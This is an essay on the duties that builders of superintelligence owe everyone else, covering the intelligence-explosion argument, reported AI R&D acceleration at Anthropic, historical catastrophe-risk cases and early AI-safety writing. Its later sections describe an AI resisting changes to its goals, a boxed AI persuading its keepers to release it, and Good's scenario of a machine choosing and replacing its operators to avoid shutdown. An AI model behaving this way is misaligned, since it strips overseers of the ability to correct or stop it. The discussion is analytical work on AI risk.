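# What Builders of Self-Improving AI and Enhanced Humans Owe the Rest of Humanity

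## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of building superintelligence, or of making a few humans far more capable than everyone else, largely concerns people who take no part in the work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company on another continent builds a superintelligent machine that might wipe out humanity, she runs the same risk as the engineers, though nobody asked for her agreement. Bostrom and colleagues argue that, in fairness, she therefore has a claim on the benefits if the machine turns out well. Other writers think the builders owe her more, and some think they owe it to her not to build the machine at all.

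A risk externality is a risk that an activity places on people who take no part in it. Driving and chemical plants both create them. The risk the girl faces is also an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The terms

The project team means the people and organisation that first build a self-improving AI or first enhance humans far beyond the present range. In 2026 the obvious candidates are frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

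A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defines it more roughly as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. Some reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human involved, as The Indian Express does in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The broader sense suits a discussion of duties better, because the risk to outsiders can grow while humans are still nominally in charge.

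The singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving intelligence changes the world faster than humans can foresee or control. Chalmers distinguishes three senses in which writers use the word. In the loosest, it means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strictest, speed and intelligence go to infinity. If computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers are themselves computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many of them happen within four years. Physics rules this out as a literal prediction. Chalmers settles on a middle sense, in which each generation of machines designs a better one, whether or not speed or intelligence goes to infinity.

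Human enhancement means raising human capacities above the normal range through genetics, drugs, implants or brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a brain on a computer). Enhanced people might find further enhancements that nobody else could, so the same feedback could start with them. Chalmers suspects that a biological core would limit the speed and design of such minds, so brain enhancement would be at best a first stage. He also sees an advantage in it, because enhanced humans would probably keep their basic human values. That is some comfort to the girl in Azerbaijan, but it depends on whose values they are, since a few enhanced people could still care very little about her village.

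Even that much is uncertain with a machine. Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people. It can fail even if the AI has no hostility toward anyone. Chalmers gives the example of a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He would not expect humans to survive in the long run under such a system.

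### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument for taking this seriously goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers restates the argument in three steps.

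1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. ("Before long" means within centuries, a deliberately cautious figure.)
2. If there is such AI, then soon after, within decades, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then soon after there will be superintelligence.

Each step includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

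Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate a machine. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight ought to manage it faster. The main reason for doubt is that the brain may depend on processes that no artificial system can reproduce. Chalmers finds little evidence for this but does not consider the question settled. His argument does not depend on whether the machine would be conscious, since he measures intelligence by behaviour, and a system that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whatever went on inside it. Forecasters have struggled to predict the date. Good expected his machine by 2000, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

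The second step depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds, but improving the process doesn't make those minds more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms do look extendible. It would be quite a coincidence if, as a doubter might argue, humans were already at or near a limit on how intelligent anything can be, or on how intelligent a system humans can build, since evolution was not directed toward either limit.

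Most of the dispute is about the third step, which needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns would make this thesis false. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines pass a hundred times the starting level after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the start, however many generations follow. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, as when Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because it suggests that greater design ability matters but leaves open whether its effect stays as large generation after generation.

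The argument also works if intelligence is not a single thing. Chalmers shows that it can use any self-amplifying capacity, as long as an increase in that capacity brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it, and also raises other capacities people care about. His example is programming ability. By 2026 this version looks more useful, because companies can measure how much programming and research their models do.

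In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must help researchers to accelerate AI progress by a given amount. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but writes here for herself. AI capabilities improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If training computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace; allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast requires multiplying labour by 4 to 9. This multiple rises towards 10 as the easy ideas run out.

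Both sceptics and believers can use this calculation. Sceptics can point to diminishing returns, since a large increase in labour produces only a modest acceleration. Cotra draws the opposite lesson. If overall progress has already doubled in speed, Cotra argues, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour enormously, and a naive extrapolation in which the gains compound puts superintelligence within a year. There are also more mundane bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint because Anthropic's AI model Claude now produces code faster than people can check it.

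Chalmers expects that if anything stops an explosion, it will be human motives rather than any of these obstacles. People may not want to create such machines, or may actively prevent their creation. The argument's conclusion is therefore conditional and leaves room for choice. Without that choice, there would be no point in asking whether a project team has a duty to hold back.

### What sets these projects apart

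A chemical plant can kill people who never worked there, but its neighbours know where it is, an inspector can close it, and after an accident the survivors can sue the owners and tighten the rules. Most laws and moral habits about dangerous work assume conditions like these.

A superintelligence project breaks nearly all of those assumptions. It puts at risk at least everyone alive when the machine arrives. The result may be irreversible, because extinction would leave no one to learn from it and a machine much more capable than its makers might prevent them from correcting a lesser mistake. A few people make the decision, perhaps one company's board and senior staff. Bostrom and colleagues note that in some scenarios the first team to succeed could gain an advantage large enough to determine the whole future.

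The potential gains from superintelligence make this a harder case than one of simple recklessness. Bostrom and colleagues describe economic growth faster by several orders of magnitude, large improvements in health, and lifespans no longer limited by ageing. They assume that superintelligence will arrive and do not claim to have shown it. On that assumption, delay could also harm people, since someone who dies of cancer during an extra decade of caution might otherwise have lived.

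### Four duties and three ways of judging risk

Writers debate four duties that a project team may have. Precaution means working to lower the risk before and during the project, including through alignment research. Disclosure means telling outsiders what the team is building and how dangerous it believes the work is. Sharing means giving part of the gains to those who bear the risk, which some writers treat as compensation. Restraint means pausing the project, or never starting it, if the risk is too high.

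How far each duty goes depends first on when one group may impose a risk on another at all. For example, a hypothetical project might have a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of curing most disease.

Expected value is the simplest test. We multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which we weigh against the lives that the cures would save. The project might well pass. If we also count all the generations that extinction would prevent, the loss becomes vastly larger, but so may the gain from a flourishing future, and the answer then depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. Because the test compares only totals, it leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits.

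A defender of individual rights objects to that. The girl has a claim that others not endanger her life, and large benefits to other people do not cancel it. Her informed consent could cancel it, meaning agreement given freely by someone who understands the risk and could refuse. But a strict right against all risk would also forbid driving past her house. Rights theorists therefore need some threshold below which a risk wrongs nobody. This leads to the idea of a tolerable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a project may still go ahead.

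Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave its best-known form, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. The test compares individual complaints without adding them together. The girl objects to a principle that lets strangers gamble with her life. A man with a fatal illness objects to a principle that forbids the only research likely to save him. The strength of her objection depends heavily on when one weighs it. Beforehand, she faces a 1% risk and may also benefit from the cures, so a guaranteed share of the benefits could weaken her objection considerably. If one imagines that the catastrophe has happened, her complaint is that strangers took her life, and a promised share is worth nothing to her.

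### How far AI does AI research in late 2026

AI now does a large part of the work of improving AI, though humans still direct it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. METR, an outside evaluator, worked with the company's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the figures The Indian Express quotes, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot properly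 check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times, after allowing for the much bigger training run that produced Anthropic's Mythos model. Such an increase in training usually brings a one-off jump in scores. All these scores also come from tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its own safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that the company based this on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, not to have met the threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI system can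 yet produce a more capable successor by itself, but warned that this could change soon. Tech Trenches quotes the warning with some scorn in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

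## Projects that risked everyone before AI, 1942 to 2010

Scientists wondered whether their own work might kill everyone long before frontier AI developers did. Physicists worried about the atomic bomb in 1942 and about particle colliders in 1999. In between, biologists worried that recombinant DNA might start an epidemic. None of the feared catastrophes happened, but each time somebody had to decide how much danger to accept on behalf of people who had no say. Enough records survive to see who decided and who checked the reasoning.

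### Igniting the atmosphere

If a nuclear explosion heated the surrounding air enough, nitrogen nuclei in the air could fuse and release energy. The fear was that this energy would heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and that the reaction would spread around the planet. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the bomb project, for the claim that Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had considered the danger by 1942.

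The best-known calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction every time two nuclei collided. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

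The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the energy losses were less than three times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, much larger than any then planned. In a fireball that big, light would also pick up energy from the hot electrons and carry it away, cooling the air further.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less sure at the end, where they allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They added that further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory settled the matter in 1979 by showing that no explosion could set off a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

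By then the first test, Trinity, was 34 years in the past. LA-602 came a year after the test, and it is unclear how closely it follows the reasoning that people relied on in July 1945. In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because scientists had to extrapolate further from known facts for the first test.

The only figure for the risk they accepted comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. The novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that he would let the project proceed only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. The calculated chance supposedly came out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*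 gives the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter.

Compton may not have based either number on a calculation. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the human race. If so, Compton at least believed that three in a million was about the highest risk he could accept in a war against a Germany that might build the bomb first.

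Compton and Oppenheimer made this choice inside a secret project, and the people who checked the physics were part of that project too. Time reported that Bethe assured a Senate committee after the war that atomic bombs were extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere or the sea. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics from outside the project, objected in early 1946, before the first underwater test. He admitted that he knew little about nuclei, but wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. His letter reached the general in charge of the bomb project, though it isn't clear that it changed anything.

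### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists were much more open about the possible dangers of their own work. By the early 1970s they could cut a gene out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. A strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape from the laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg's group admitted that the danger was conjectural, but researchers appear to have complied.

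About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match containment to each experiment's estimated risk, using a four-level scale. At the lowest level, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks, at lower air pressure than outside, and change their clothes on the way in. The participants also asked for bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A team copying the DNA of a warm-blooded animal, for example, would need both moderate physical containment and a weakened strain. The participants thought some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, should not go ahead with the containment then available.

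Nobody at Asilomar put a number on the acceptable risk. This mattered less than it would have in 1945, because an accident would probably have started small and people would have learned from it. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as research continued without causing the feared harm.

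The main criticism was that scientists had made the decisions themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting dealt only with laboratory accidents. In the biologists' defence, they raised the alarm themselves before anyone was hurt, even though doing so set back their own work. But the experiments were rated largely by people who wanted to do them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, halted the riskier work and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study it. The board recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, which suggests that outsiders can judge such work without simply banning it.

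### Strangelets and colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter to a science magazine raised the possibility that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reassuring reply but, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), also mentioned strangelets, apparently as an afterthought. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable one with a negative charge might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press still covered it.

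Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough and have a negative charge, and the collider to be capable of making them. The physicists considered each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

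They also had an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, causing similar collisions, and the Moon is still there. One can calculate an upper limit on the risk at RHIC from the Moon's survival, but that limit depends enormously on which collisions count as similar.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that the Moon's survival under cosmic rays does not show that RHIC is safe. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, and any strangelet might fly off so fast that it breaks up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly and survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. Since supernovae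 are rare, the risk at RHIC could be at most about two in a billion per year. They concluded that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years.

Kent objected that this doesn't follow. Two in a billion per year adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so their evidence was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. He then multiplied each bound by the six billion people alive. The table applies his method to all the bounds over RHIC's planned ten-year life.

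| Evidence that the risk is low | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernova rate | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 | no limit |

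The bottom row is the Moon's closest match to RHIC, but it doesn't rule anything out. Jaffe and colleagues took the top row most seriously because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies.

Kent doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. (By the same arithmetic, Compton's three in a million came to about 7,000 deaths in the world of 1945.) Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, called the multiplication "absurd". He had a point if anyone took 120 as a forecast, since it is an upper bound, and Kent himself says the true risk is zero if current physics is right. But Dar and colleagues had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance on its own, so it matters whether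 a risk that high would be acceptable.

For comparison, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. The equivalent limit for killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would tighten it to 10⁻²². He accepts that these limits may be too strict, since they leave out the research's possible benefits. He is more critical of the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. A natural risk doesn't justify adding an artificial one, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies doesn't excuse an industry that kills 10,000 bystanders a year.

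The Brookhaven reviewers at first said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they improved the calculation, removed the phrase and said that they would not judge what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, though, the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the original version, and Brookhaven's website still sent readers to that version in 2003. As far as he knew, nobody asked the government for a new decision after the paper was corrected.

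### When the safety argument is wrong

All these numbers share a weakness that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out formally. A physicist who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

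A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose the reported figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand.

- If the argument is sound: 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about 10⁻⁹.
- If the argument is flawed: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

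The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. A smaller official figure would barely lower the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the bigger machine at CERN near Geneva. With that figure in the example, the total is still one in a million.

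One flaw in a thousand is the low end of an estimate that Ord and colleagues cite for the share of biomedical papers that journals would retract if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. The high end is one in a hundred. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each gives a 0.3% chance that it fails somewhere. Bomb designers made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction in one of the ingredients. The safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They repaired the argument and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

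The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to defend, and Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand only for illustration. Jaffe and colleagues had already argued that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Losing one proof of safety still leaves the other reasons for thinking a machine safe. Ord and colleagues answer that somebody then has to spell those reasons out. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and only one in 10,000 such arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must still be below 0.15%. That is believable for strangelets as long as the several surprises in physics they require are independent of each other.

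Ord and colleagues also recommend independence as the remedy. They praise the LHC's black-hole review, by Giddings and Mangano, for combining three arguments. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that were wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues also suggest appointing a "red team" to try to demonstrate a danger while another team tries to assess it objectively.

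A project needs this kind of scrutiny once someone can describe how it might cause the disaster. This reasoning does not forbid every act that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, which means that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel.

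### How much carries over to AI

The world's survival is poor evidence that people ran these projects well. The atmosphere could not have caught fire whatever Compton decided, and if it could have, there might be nobody left to criticise him. The cases show that specialists can spot a danger early, and that biologists once stopped work because of one. They also show that experts can badly misjudge risks from their own field. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the outcome to help set limits on acceptable risk before anyone had an experiment to defend. Brookhaven had no such limit, and Los Alamos had one only if Buck's account is right.

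These precedents are much less useful for judging how dangerous an AI project is. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like RHIC's many times, but nobody can point to a planet where superintelligence turned out well. The bacteria discussed at Asilomar would not try to escape the laboratory, as a superintelligent AI might. The claimed probabilities of disaster are also much higher for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that people who worry about tiny probabilities would have to prohibit almost anything, and replies that those claimed for AI are far from tiny. If the probability is 10%, a one-in-a-million correction for flawed arguments hardly matters. One proposed limit for AI, 2%, is more than 6,000 times Compton's.

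Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sees a parallel between how the Los Alamos physicists and OpenAI treated their own doubts. LA-602 called for further work, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but that further research was needed. Häggström's chronology is slightly off, since LA-602 came after the Trinity test. Still, Teller's letter to Fermi suggests that the physicists knew even less when they set off the bomb, and OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for the research.

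## The first duties named for builders of superintelligence, 1960 to 2004

The atomic bomb and the gold-ion collider had no goals, so their builders only had to work out what might go wrong. The builders of a superintelligent machine also have to decide what goals to give it. Between 1960 and 2004, a few writers began to treat this technical problem as a question of what the builders owe everyone else.

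### Wiener, Good and the problem of control

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He often met people who believed that a machine could produce only what someone had put into it, and that its owner could therefore always step in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered them with the example of programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scored each possible move on factors like pieces gained and freedom of movement. Now and then it stopped playing and used the record of earlier games to work out which weighting of those factors best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who no longer had a working understanding of how it chose its moves.

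Wiener thought the speed of machines added to the danger. People might eventually understand what any machine was doing, but perhaps long after it had finished, so they wouldn't know when to switch it off. He imagined a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months ago, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. A machine that learned to fight by playing war games could do far more harm. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener concluded that when people can't stop a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

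He doubted that obedience would solve the problem. Slave owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but he argued that a slave could not be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters.

Wiener also thought scientists had a duty to speak out. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, in which he describes deciding to give up secrecy and tell the public about the dangers of the new machines. Precaution and disclosure therefore both appear very early. But Wiener never had to say whose purpose counts when people want different things, because his factory has one owner and his war machine serves one country.

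I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that his remark about the last invention holds provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people usually leave out this condition when they quote him. It is an odd safeguard because the builders would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to make it so. Good began the same paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not urging delay.

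*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects quotations in which Good was more specific. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why people couldn't rely on cutting off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well and pick older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. He wanted people to watch the motivation of machines as they should watch that of politicians. He also proposed an association to study the implications, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. By 1998 he was gloomier. In a short autobiography for an award, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would keep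 anyone from stopping the machines.

### From hastening the singularity to making it safe

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was at first an enthusiast for superintelligence, and his early writing implied that a project's main duty to the world was to succeed in building it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end. He also wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, which he called the first attempt to sketch a complete path to that goal, and said that he meant to spend his life making it real.

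He already had an opinion about how projects should treat each other. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, a 1999 mailing-list message, he wondered whether Singularitarians should adopt a rule against suppressing dangerous technology. Without one, rival groups might be so busy sabotaging each other that a disaster caught them all, and an AI project forced to hide would escape public supervision and error correction. He wasn't sure about the rule, and it plainly suited someone who wanted AI built. But he assumed that outside scrutiny makes a project safer, which few AI developers would openly deny today.

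Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and his emphasis soon shifted to the machine's goals. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out to describe the design a benevolent AI would need and to analyse how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalls thinking at sixteen that he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and let it run. By twenty he had accepted that somebody had to work out what it should aim at, and he immediately asked what would happen if the programmers got that wrong. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would then no longer pursue the original one. A responsible project would therefore have to keep the goal correctable, even as the machine rewrote itself.

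Wiener told builders to be sure of the machine's purpose before starting it. Yudkowsky asked more of them because he expected them to be wrong even when they were sure.

### Whom the machine should serve

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on the people outside the project that builds a superintelligence. He argues that the designers choose the machine's first motives and that there may be no second chance to choose them, because a superintelligence could be powerful enough to block any attempt to interfere with it. Even one that could only exchange text with its keepers might persuade them to let it out.

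The machine would have no reason to replace its top goal either. If the goal is X, the machine judges every option by how much X results, and turning itself into a machine that pursues Y would usually mean less X. In the same way, Bostrom says, someone who cares about you doesn't want to become a person who would hurt you. If he is right, the machine would keep the goal it was first given, even if that goal was a bad choice. The argument also assumes a machine with one clearly defined top goal, which Bostrom admits humans don't have. He sees this as a reason to build the machine that way.

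He thinks the goal should be philanthropic. At least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what the machine can provide. He doesn't fix the proportions. If the gains are vast, even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life, so it matters less who gets most than that nobody gets nothing. (His later common good principle, that superintelligence should be built only for the benefit of all humanity, grew out of the same concern.)

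A team building superintelligence can fail the rest of humanity by mistake, with a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories or creates an attractive world that has permanently lost something essential to human life. It can also fail them on purpose, by building a machine to serve only its creators or the people who funded it. Safety research helps prevent mistakes, but it makes deliberate selfishness more dangerous, because a selfish team that understands its machine is more likely to get what it wants at everyone else's expense. Bostrom still favoured building superintelligence as soon as it could be done with great care.

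That leaves the problem of what would be good for everyone. Bostrom suggests asking the machine to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes if they had thought for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. Good had suggested something similar in 1982, when he said one might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. Both suggestions need a machine that already tries to answer faithfully. They also leave open what to do if people still disagree after all that thought.

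### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper is an attempt to spell out such a procedure. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he said but doesn't help him, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive and to questions much harder than boxes. Roughly, the AI would go through these steps:

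1. Model people's minds in as much detail as the later steps require.
2. Predict what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster.
3. Allow for the kind of person they wish they were. Fred might decide to kill Steve and tell himself that Steve is a danger to others. If he really just hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, then the killing is no part of his volition.
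4. Predict how people would change one another if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. Find the wishes on which people then agree, and act on those. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, leave the options open.
6. Check whether people would want their wishes worked out and interpreted in this way, and change the procedure if they wouldn't.

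For Yudkowsky, coherence requires strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, not just a majority, and no strong opposition. The wishes must also be reasonably predictable and consistent. A person who would refuse a banana tomorrow if offered one, but complain if not, has a muddled wish that should carry less weight. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore block a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

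Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

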